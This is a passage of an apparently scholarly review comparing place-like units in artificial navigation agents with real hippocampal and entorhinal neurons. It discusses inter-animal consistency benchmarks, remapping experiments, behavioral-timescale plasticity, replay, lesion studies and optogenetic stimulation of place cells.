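This arrangement makes the strategy component harder to interpret. From the south, both rules require a right turn and the cues are the same, so a network with fixed connections and a memory that is reset before each trial should show much the same activity under either rule. Pedamonti and colleagues recorded the activity partway through training, when the connections were still changing from block to block. Some of the separation between rules may come from those changes.

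The restricted-view recurrent agent also had the most compact activity maps and the highest spatial information, with values similar to those reported for rat CA1. However, as on Jude and Hennig's track, a unit that only counted steps could score just as well, and the study does not compare these scores with those of an untrained network.

### Predicting one animal's neurons from other animals

Pedamonti and colleagues do not report how closely one rat's components matched another's, so it is hard to judge whether the recurrent agent's match was good or merely better than the alternatives. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) calculated a between-animal standard of this kind for the medial entorhinal cortex. This region contains grid cells and border cells, but also many neurons with no easily described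 pattern.

The researchers' main data came from 620 neurons in 12 mice that foraged in a square arena one metre across. To predict a neuron's activity in one mouse, they fitted a weighted sum of the activity maps of neurons pooled from the other mice, using a random fifth of the locations. They then correlated the prediction with the neuron's real activity at the remaining locations. The median correlation, which they call inter-animal consistency, was above 0.8. Neurons with no recognizable pattern were at least as predictable as grid cells.

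Pairing each neuron instead with its single best match in the other mice gave a correlation of only about 0.5. The populations therefore contained similar information, but a given neuron often had no close counterpart in another mouse.

Nayebi and colleagues then predicted the same neurons' activity from the units of artificial networks instead of from the other mice. A network scores 100 per cent if its predictions are as accurate as those made from the other mice. The networks received a simulated animal's velocity and learned to output either the animal's coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells.

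| Model and test | Share of the between-animal standard |
|---|---|
| Best network, trained in an arena of the same size | Nearly 100% |
| Best network, trained in a larger arena | 90% |
| Best network, tested on a virtual track | 82% |
| Best network, tested on the track with landmark positions as extra input | Nearly 100% |
| Linear models based only on simulated place cells | About 50% |

The network that best matched the recorded neurons had units whose activity could not be negative and a gate that controlled how much of its old state it kept. It had learned to output place-cell activity, and networks that output coordinates did worse. Trained networks consistently beat untrained ones of the same design, so the weighted sums alone do not explain the high scores. A model designed to produce only grid cells poorly matched the recorded population as a whole.

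As with Banino and colleagues' network, the designers supplied the target place fields, here with the centre-and-surround shape that favours grid-like units.

### Reward and changed routes

Nayebi and colleagues also used recordings of 598 neurons from seven rats, made with and without a reward zone in the arena. Their best network predicted the neurons' activity well in each condition separately but poorly across both. Adding an input that signalled the reward zone hardly helped.

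The predictions improved substantially when the simulated animal took direct paths to the zone, as rats do, even though the network was the same and had no information about reward. Training on a mixture of random and direct paths improved them a little more. Much of the apparent effect of reward on entorhinal neurons may therefore come from the way animals move when there is a reward. The shifted fields in Lin and colleagues' agent could have the same explanation.

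### What a good fit establishes

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose between-animal consistency as the general pass mark for models of the brain. A model passes if it differs from the animals no more than they differ from each other. This is a better standard than beating other models, but part of the test is that a statistical comparison finds no difference, which is easy to achieve with few animals. Five rats, for example, provide only ten pairs to compare.

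A model may also pass because the experiment was too simple. Nayebi and colleagues conclude this about their own result and doubt that the entorhinal cortex is a network like their best one. They suggest further tests in environments with corridors, loops and changing rewards. Their choice of test locations also made the task easier. The recorded maps were smoothed, and the training locations were scattered at random, so about five in six test locations away from the walls had at least one training location next to them. Predicting a whole unseen corner of the arena would have been harder.

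Networks with different mechanisms can fit neural recordings equally well. Nayebi and colleagues' second-best design, an LSTM, predicted the neurons about as well as the best one. When they silenced every unit that met a lenient criterion for grid cells, the best network's performance fell slightly more than when they silenced the same number of other units, while the LSTM's fell slightly less. Neither network lost more than a few per cent of its performance, but the two lead to opposite predictions about what grid cells contribute, and their fits to the recordings are too similar to choose between them.

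Studies of vision have found the same problem. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) describes models of visual cortex that predict neurons about equally well but differ in the geometry of their activity. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that regression scores for 141 motion-sensitive neurons only weakly distinguished between models.

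Weighted sums pose a further problem for place cells because they can create a field that no unit in the model has. The table shows three units on a track with five positions. Each is silent at the start of the track and then becomes steadily more active towards the far end.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
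| A − 2 × B + C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row perfectly predicts a place cell at position 3, though all three units are most active at position 5. A population can therefore match recorded place cells even if it has no place-like units in the middle of the track.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, argue more broadly that such scores may reveal more about regression than about the brain. They cite a case where the best-fitting models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit. Nayebi and colleagues' results partly address this criticism, because their untrained networks scored worse than the trained ones despite having the same regression and number of units. This shows that training improved the scores, but not that it produced the right mechanism.

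Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose restricting the mapping between model and brain to the kinds needed to predict one animal's neural activity from another's, and predicting in both directions. They tested candidate mappings on copies of a vision network that differed only in their random starting connections and the order of their training images. Matching individual units was too strict and missed similarities between the same layer in different copies. A very flexible mapping blurred the differences between layers. The best mapping accounted for how each unit turned its summed input into activity.

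Predicting neurons from agent units and agent units from neurons would not solve the problem with place fields if the mappings were linear. Five place cells, one for each position on the track, can reproduce units A, B and C exactly. If two units that start rising earlier are added to A, B and C, the five units can reproduce all five place cells.

A better test for single cells compares their properties without fitting anything. Nayebi and colleagues did this for grid cells by comparing the distribution of gridness scores in each network with that in the mice. Their best network was the only design whose scores they could not distinguish from those of the mice. In most designs, training worsened the match to the mouse distribution, although it improved the network's predictions of the neurons' activity.

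In a talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi (2025) still listed a single model of both the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus as a next step. A first test of Pedamonti and colleagues' agents would be to calculate the same component errors between individual rats, then compare the number, size and heading dependence of place fields in each agent and each rat.

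## Remapping, fast learning and interventions in real place cells

Researchers have usually recorded an agent's units after training, in a familiar environment. But some of the most distinctive properties of place cells appear only when an experimenter changes the enclosure, records a field as it forms, or interferes with the cells.

### Enclosures of different size and shape

When the experimenters turned or removed the white card on the wall of Muller and Kubie's grey cylinder, place fields kept their size and shape. Changing the enclosure had larger effects. The rats chased food pellets in a small cylinder, a small rectangle, and versions of both with every dimension doubled, each with a white card on the same side.

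| Enclosures compared | No field in either | Field in only one | Related fields | Unrelated fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape, different size | 9 | 14 | 16 | 5 |
| Different shape | 9 | 42 | 1 | 26 |

The table counts comparisons, so one cell can appear several times. Fields are related if they are in corresponding positions. When the enclosure's shape changed, a cell's field in one enclosure did not help predict its field in the other.

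The changes in size count against the idea that place cells simply detect views. A unit that detected a view would have a related field in the doubled cylinder, as in Kidachi and Kikuchi's larger environments, and that field would be twice as wide, with four times the area. Only 9 of 25 cells had a related field, and these fields averaged 0.87 times the original area. The rats had covered the large floor less thoroughly, but two corrections for this raised the ratio only to 1.73 and 2.49. Measuring the change in field area would also be a useful test for Kidachi and Kikuchi's agent.

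Muller and Kubie also placed a barrier 23 centimetres wide across the middle of a cell's field. Firing nearly stopped in 9 of 10 cells. A transparent barrier worked as well as an opaque one, the barrier's lead base alone had no effect, and a barrier far from the field changed nothing. This suggests that the barrier suppressed firing by blocking the rat's path rather than its view.

### Changes of rate without changes of place

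Leutgeb, Leutgeb and colleagues (2005) found in *Independent Codes for Spatial and Episodic Memory in Hippocampal Neuronal Ensembles* that a cell can change how strongly it fires without changing where it fires. They recorded 330 cells in CA3 and 487 in CA1 from ten rats. In some sessions, the recording box stayed in one spot while its walls changed between black and white or its shape changed between square and circular. In others, the rats visited identical black square boxes in two different rooms. The table gives medians.

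| Comparison | CA3: correlation between maps | CA3: change in firing rate | CA1: correlation between maps | CA1: change in firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same box, same spot | 0.94 | 1.3-fold | 0.88 | 1.3-fold |
| Black and white walls | 0.82 | 3.9-fold | 0.78 | 1.5-fold |
| Square and circle | 0.83 | 6.9-fold | 0.65 | 1.9-fold |
| Identical boxes in two rooms | −0.10 | 61.6-fold | 0.00 | 2.4-fold |

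The correlation between two maps doesn't depend on their overall firing rates. If two maps have the same shape, their correlation is 1 even if the cell fires 14 times a second at the centre of its field in one box and twice a second in the other. New walls left most CA3 fields where they were but greatly raised or lowered their firing rates, which Leutgeb and colleagues call rate remapping. A new room changed both location and rate, which they call global remapping.

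This appears to conflict with Muller and Kubie's finding that fields in cylinders and rectangles were unrelated. Leutgeb and colleagues suggest that much of the earlier evidence for remapping within one place may have reflected changes in firing rate. Muller and Kubie counted a field only where a cell fired more than once a second, so a steep drop in rate would have looked like a lost field. That could explain many of the 42 comparisons in which a cell had a field in only one enclosure, but not the 26 in which its fields were unrelated. Leutgeb and colleagues add that some kinds of training may produce global remapping even in one place.

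Experience affects remapping. Bostock and colleagues swapped the white card in a cylinder for a black one. According to *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, the maps of 16 of 36 cells matched after a simple rotation, while those of 19 others changed in more complicated ways. Few cells changed at the first swap. *Hippocampal Signatures of Episodic Memory* reports that the cells began to respond differently to the two cards only after several alternations.

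### Remapping tests for an agent

An agent's units can appear to remap just because the image has changed. In the eight-metre corridor with a poster at each end, three units with fixed connections had fields at different places. If the west poster were twice as wide, units A and B would stop firing everywhere, while unit C would become more than twice as active beside the west wall and its field would extend a metre further. Maps made before and after the change would show lost fields and a large change in firing rate, even though the units had learned nothing.

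Local changes can be equally uninformative. *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment* describes 29 cells from five rats in a row of compartments. When the experimenters changed one compartment from white to black, the cells' firing changed only there. A network that only detected views would give the same result if the walls hid the altered compartment from the others.

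A convincing test has to include cases in which place cells change their response while the image stays the same. One such case is a barrier that the agent cannot see. The barrier does not alter the image, so the units of a network with fixed connections and no memory could not respond to it. Those of a recurrent network might, once the agent had bumped into it. Another case is repeated alternation between two wall patterns. A network with fixed connections and no memory would have the same maps on the first visit and the tenth, whereas Bostock's cells changed with experience.

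For a basic comparison, an experimenter could train one agent in several enclosures, freeze its connections, and map the same units in each enclosure, then again in the first. Muller and Kubie's rats had also been trained in all four enclosures, and their cells' original fields generally returned when the standard cylinder was put back. Networks that switch maps when they receive a signal identifying the room pass part of this test, but their switching depends largely on that signal.

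A field's location and strength also need separate measures. Liu and Borisyuk rescaled the maps from their shortcut maze to the same variance, which would hide rate remapping. Correlation drops to about zero once a compact field has moved by more than its own width, so it can't distinguish a move of half a metre from one across the room. *Beyond correlation* proposes measures based on optimal transport, which account for how far activity would have to move to turn one map into the other.

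### Place fields that form in one or a few laps

Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, watched place fields appear in previously silent cells. They recorded from inside single CA1 cells while mice with their heads held still ran laps on a treadmill. For at least the first five minutes, none of the cells fired at any particular location. Then each cell had a plateau potential, a long electrical surge that starts in the cell's input branches. The surge occurred naturally in 7 cells, and the experimenters induced it at a chosen point in the other 20.

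On later laps the cell had a place field near that point. Natural fields took an average of 1.4 laps with a plateau to form, and induced fields took 5.1.

Under the traditional rule, a connection strengthens when its input helps the cell fire within tens of milliseconds. In these cells, inputs strengthened even if they were active seconds before or after the plateau. A mouse covers more ground in those seconds when it runs faster, so the fields were wider. Running 10 centimetres per second faster during the laps that created a field added about 25 centimetres to its width.

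Bittner and colleagues then measured the timing in slices of hippocampus. Pairing an input with a simultaneous plateau five times roughly tripled the input's strength. The effect faded with a time constant of 1.31 seconds for inputs before the plateau and 0.69 seconds for inputs after it. By these figures, an input active one second before the plateau gains 47 per cent of the maximum increase, and one active a second after it gains 23 per cent. The field therefore lies mostly before the point where the plateau occurred. The successor representation predicts the same backward stretch, but this mechanism doesn't require the animal to average over many journeys.

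Place fields that form abruptly can form late. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, mice had on average run 22.6 laps before a new field appeared, and the cell had been active at that location on only 1.2 of them.

*All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* later reported using light instead of injected current to trigger plateaus at a chosen spot in a virtual arena, in 32 cells from eight mice. The plasticity rule also applies to cells that already have a field. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, a second plateau near the first field moves that field to the new location, while one far away gives the cell an additional field. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* attributes this to weak inputs strengthening and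 strong ones weakening. The chemical mechanism is still unclear.

If rewards make plateaus more likely, as Bittner and colleagues speculate, the rule could help to explain why place fields gather at goals.

### Gradient training and memory within an episode

The agents instead learn by gradient training, which measures the error in the network's output, calculates how each connection contributed to it, and changes all the connections slightly to reduce it. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents trained for 4,000 trials, and Lin and colleagues' agent needed about 350 million frames. A plateau, by contrast, changes the inputs to one cell and doesn't require an error signal to be sent back through the network. Which inputs change depends on when they were active and how strong they already were.

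The totals exaggerate the difference, because a mouse begins the experiment with a working hippocampus while an agent begins with random connections. A fairer comparison would be to take a trained agent, add something new to its environment, continue training, and count how many passes a unit needs to gain a stable field. Nobody seems to have measured this in the agents described here. One large gradient update could in principle create a field in a single pass, but large updates tend to disrupt what the network has already learned.

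A defender of the comparison can reply that recurrent agents do learn quickly, but without changing their connections. Banino and colleagues' agent found a goal once and then returned to it from new starting points within the same episode. Slow training had set its connections, but its activity and stored goal code held the information about that particular goal. A unit in such an agent could be silent at a location on the first visit and active there on the second, much like a CA1 cell that has just gained a field.

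This is a good reply about behaviour, because it shows that a network with fixed connections can adapt after one experience if its training included many problems of the same kind. But a recurrent state lasts only while the network maintains it, and experimenters usually reset it at the end of an episode. Strengthened connections persist while the cell is silent, so a rat can leave a room and have the same place fields when it returns. To see which kind of memory an agent's unit depends on, an experimenter could let the unit gain its field, reset the recurrent state, and put the agent back in the same room. If the field is missing until the agent has explored again, it depended on the recurrent state.

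Artificial networks can also have fast plasticity. *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* describes a simulated network whose connections change by the same kind of rule that Bittner and colleagues found. An agent with such connections could be trained slowly on navigation in general and still memorize a new room in one visit.

### Replay in rats and in agents

Place cells also fire in sequence while an animal stands still. In 2006 Foster and Wilson reported recordings of CA1 cells in rats that ran back and forth between two reward sites. When the rats paused, cells with fields along the track fired in rapid succession, often in the reverse of the order the rat had just passed their fields. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* reports that this happened on a new track after only one lap.

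Replay can also run forwards, towards a place the rat is about to visit. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) gave rats a goal that moved every day. Before a journey, the replayed sequences tended to run from the rat's current position to the goal, according to *The content of hippocampal “replay”*.

In many such experiments, different goals also require different routes, so the sequences might reflect only the upcoming movements. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* addresses this problem with recordings from the three seconds before animals left their starting wells. CA1 sequences in that period differed by destination.

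*The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting* summarises a talk in which Jadhav reported suppressing hippocampal activity in rats during ripples, the bursts in which much replay occurs. The rats became worse at learning a task that required spatial working memory, but showed no noticeable loss of memory for fixed locations. The suppression removed everything that happens during a ripple, so the result does not show that the order of the cells' firing matters.

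Many artificial agents use a procedure called experience replay, which has little in common with hippocampal replay beyond the name. A deep Q-network stores past steps, each with an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. During training, the program draws stored steps at random and uses them to adjust the network's connections. The stored images come from outside the network, usually in no spatial order, and the replay doesn't happen while the agent pauses in the maze. Agents trained with PPO, such as Liu and Borisyuk's, discard their experience after a few updates.

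Both procedures could still serve a similar purpose, which is to learn more from each journey. Suppose an agent walks once from place 1 to place 5 and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. It then replays the four steps and sets the value of each place to the reward on that step plus 0.9 times the value of the next place.

| Order of replay | Value of place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
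| Forwards, once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backwards, once | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Replaying the steps forwards would take four passes to produce the second row. Reverse replay would therefore be an efficient way to spread information about a reward, although this calculation does not show that rats use it for that purpose.

An experimenter looking for something closer to hippocampal replay would have to stop the agent and hold its view constant. Only a recurrent network's activity can keep changing under these conditions, as it did when Jude and Hennig stopped their agent at a junction.

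### Damage to the hippocampus

The classic evidence that rats need the hippocampus for navigation comes from the water maze. In a 1982 experiment, Morris and colleagues removed the hippocampus from rats. The rats did badly at finding a hidden platform over 30 trials but had no difficulty finding a visible one over 13 (*Aniracetam Does Not Alter Cognitive and Affective Behavior in Adult C57BL/6J Mice*). When tested later, they also failed to remember where the hidden platform had been (*A critical review of the allocentric spatial representation and its neural underpinnings*).

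Rats with hippocampal damage still get somewhat better at finding the platform. Many learn to swim in a circle at the platform's distance from the wall, according to *Evidence of allocentric spatial learning in male rats with large lesions*. Liu and Borisyuk's agents often did the same early in training, which made them more like these rats than like intact ones in this respect.

Another version of the task suggests that the damage mainly affects fast learning. The experimenters put a landmark in the pool at a fixed offset from the hidden platform and moved both together after every four trials. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* reports that rats with hippocampal damage did better than intact rats on the first trial after a move, because intact rats lingered at the old location. The damaged rats then improved little over the next three trials,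 although they learned almost normally from one session to the next. An agent without memory would also be expected to learn a fixed relation to a landmark gradually.

Newer work suggests that rats don't always need the hippocampus for allocentric navigation. The study of male rats with large lesions reports evidence that they can still learn allocentrically, and *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. If these findings hold up, even an agent that takes flexible routes to a fixed goal gives only weak evidence that it has something like a hippocampal map.

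Lesions are also an imprecise test of what place cells do, and *Behavior is movement only but how to interpret it* calls complete removal a crude approach. The equivalent in an agent would be to delete a whole layer, and we would learn very little about its place-like units from that.

### Stimulating place cells

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, used light to activate selected place cells in mice. The mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to stop in an unmarked reward zone, wait three seconds and lick at least three times to get sugar water. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial. The experimenters recorded about 600 CA1 neurons per session, found those with place fields, and activated a selected group for one second as the mouse passed the middle of the track.

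Activating cells with fields in the reward zone made the mice lick more at the point of stimulation, well before the zone. On average only about 15 of the targeted cells responded, and the effect was larger in sessions where more responded. Activating cells with fields near the start, or cells without place fields, did not increase licking. More of the cells without place fields responded, so general excitation cannot explain the result.

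The reward-zone cells may have signalled more than a location. The mice also slowed down, licked and expected sugar water in that zone, and Robinson and colleagues selected the cells only by where they fired. Some could have been reward cells like those Gauthier and Tank found. The cells from the start of the track provide better evidence for a place signal, since nothing rewarding happened there. Activating them halfway along made the mice spend more time beyond the reward zone, as if they had underestimated how far they had come. When they overshot, they also licked less as they passed through the zone. But the increase in overshoots was significant only compared with sessions in which the experimenters activated reward-zone cells.

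The stimulation also suppressed other place cells, including some that the experimenters had not targeted, and afterwards many place fields had moved towards the middle of the track. Over successive trials, the mice began to slow down before they reached the point of stimulation. Some of their behaviour may therefore reflect what they learned from the stimulation, and not only what the cells normally signal.

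Setting one activation in a goal-tracking channel of the cheese-seeking network could redirect the simulated mouse without changing the network's connections, which makes the edit easier to interpret in one respect. Experimenters can also run the same maze with and without the edit, and inspect every unit. Robinson and colleagues' stimulation has the advantage that it produced less activity in each cell than the animal's own passage through the cell's place field did, whereas an edited activation can easily exceed anything the network produces by itself.

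Both methods show that added activity can change behaviour, but only silencing or disrupting the chosen cells or units can show that behaviour normally depends on them. On this point, the evidence from some agents is more specific than that from these animal experiments, because Vijayabaskaran and Cheng disrupted place-like units and compared the effect with that of disrupting other units.

A closer counterpart to the mouse experiment would need an agent that has to perform a specific action at the goal. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents must choose to stop there, but they have no known place-like units. In an agent with both a stop action and place-like units, an experimenter could activate units with fields at the goal while the agent is halfway there and see whether it stops early. Robinson and colleagues' controls could be reproduced by activating equal numbers of units with fields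 at the start, and of units without fields. Repeating the test after moving the goal would help to separate a signal for the place from one for the reward, which the mouse experiment could not do.
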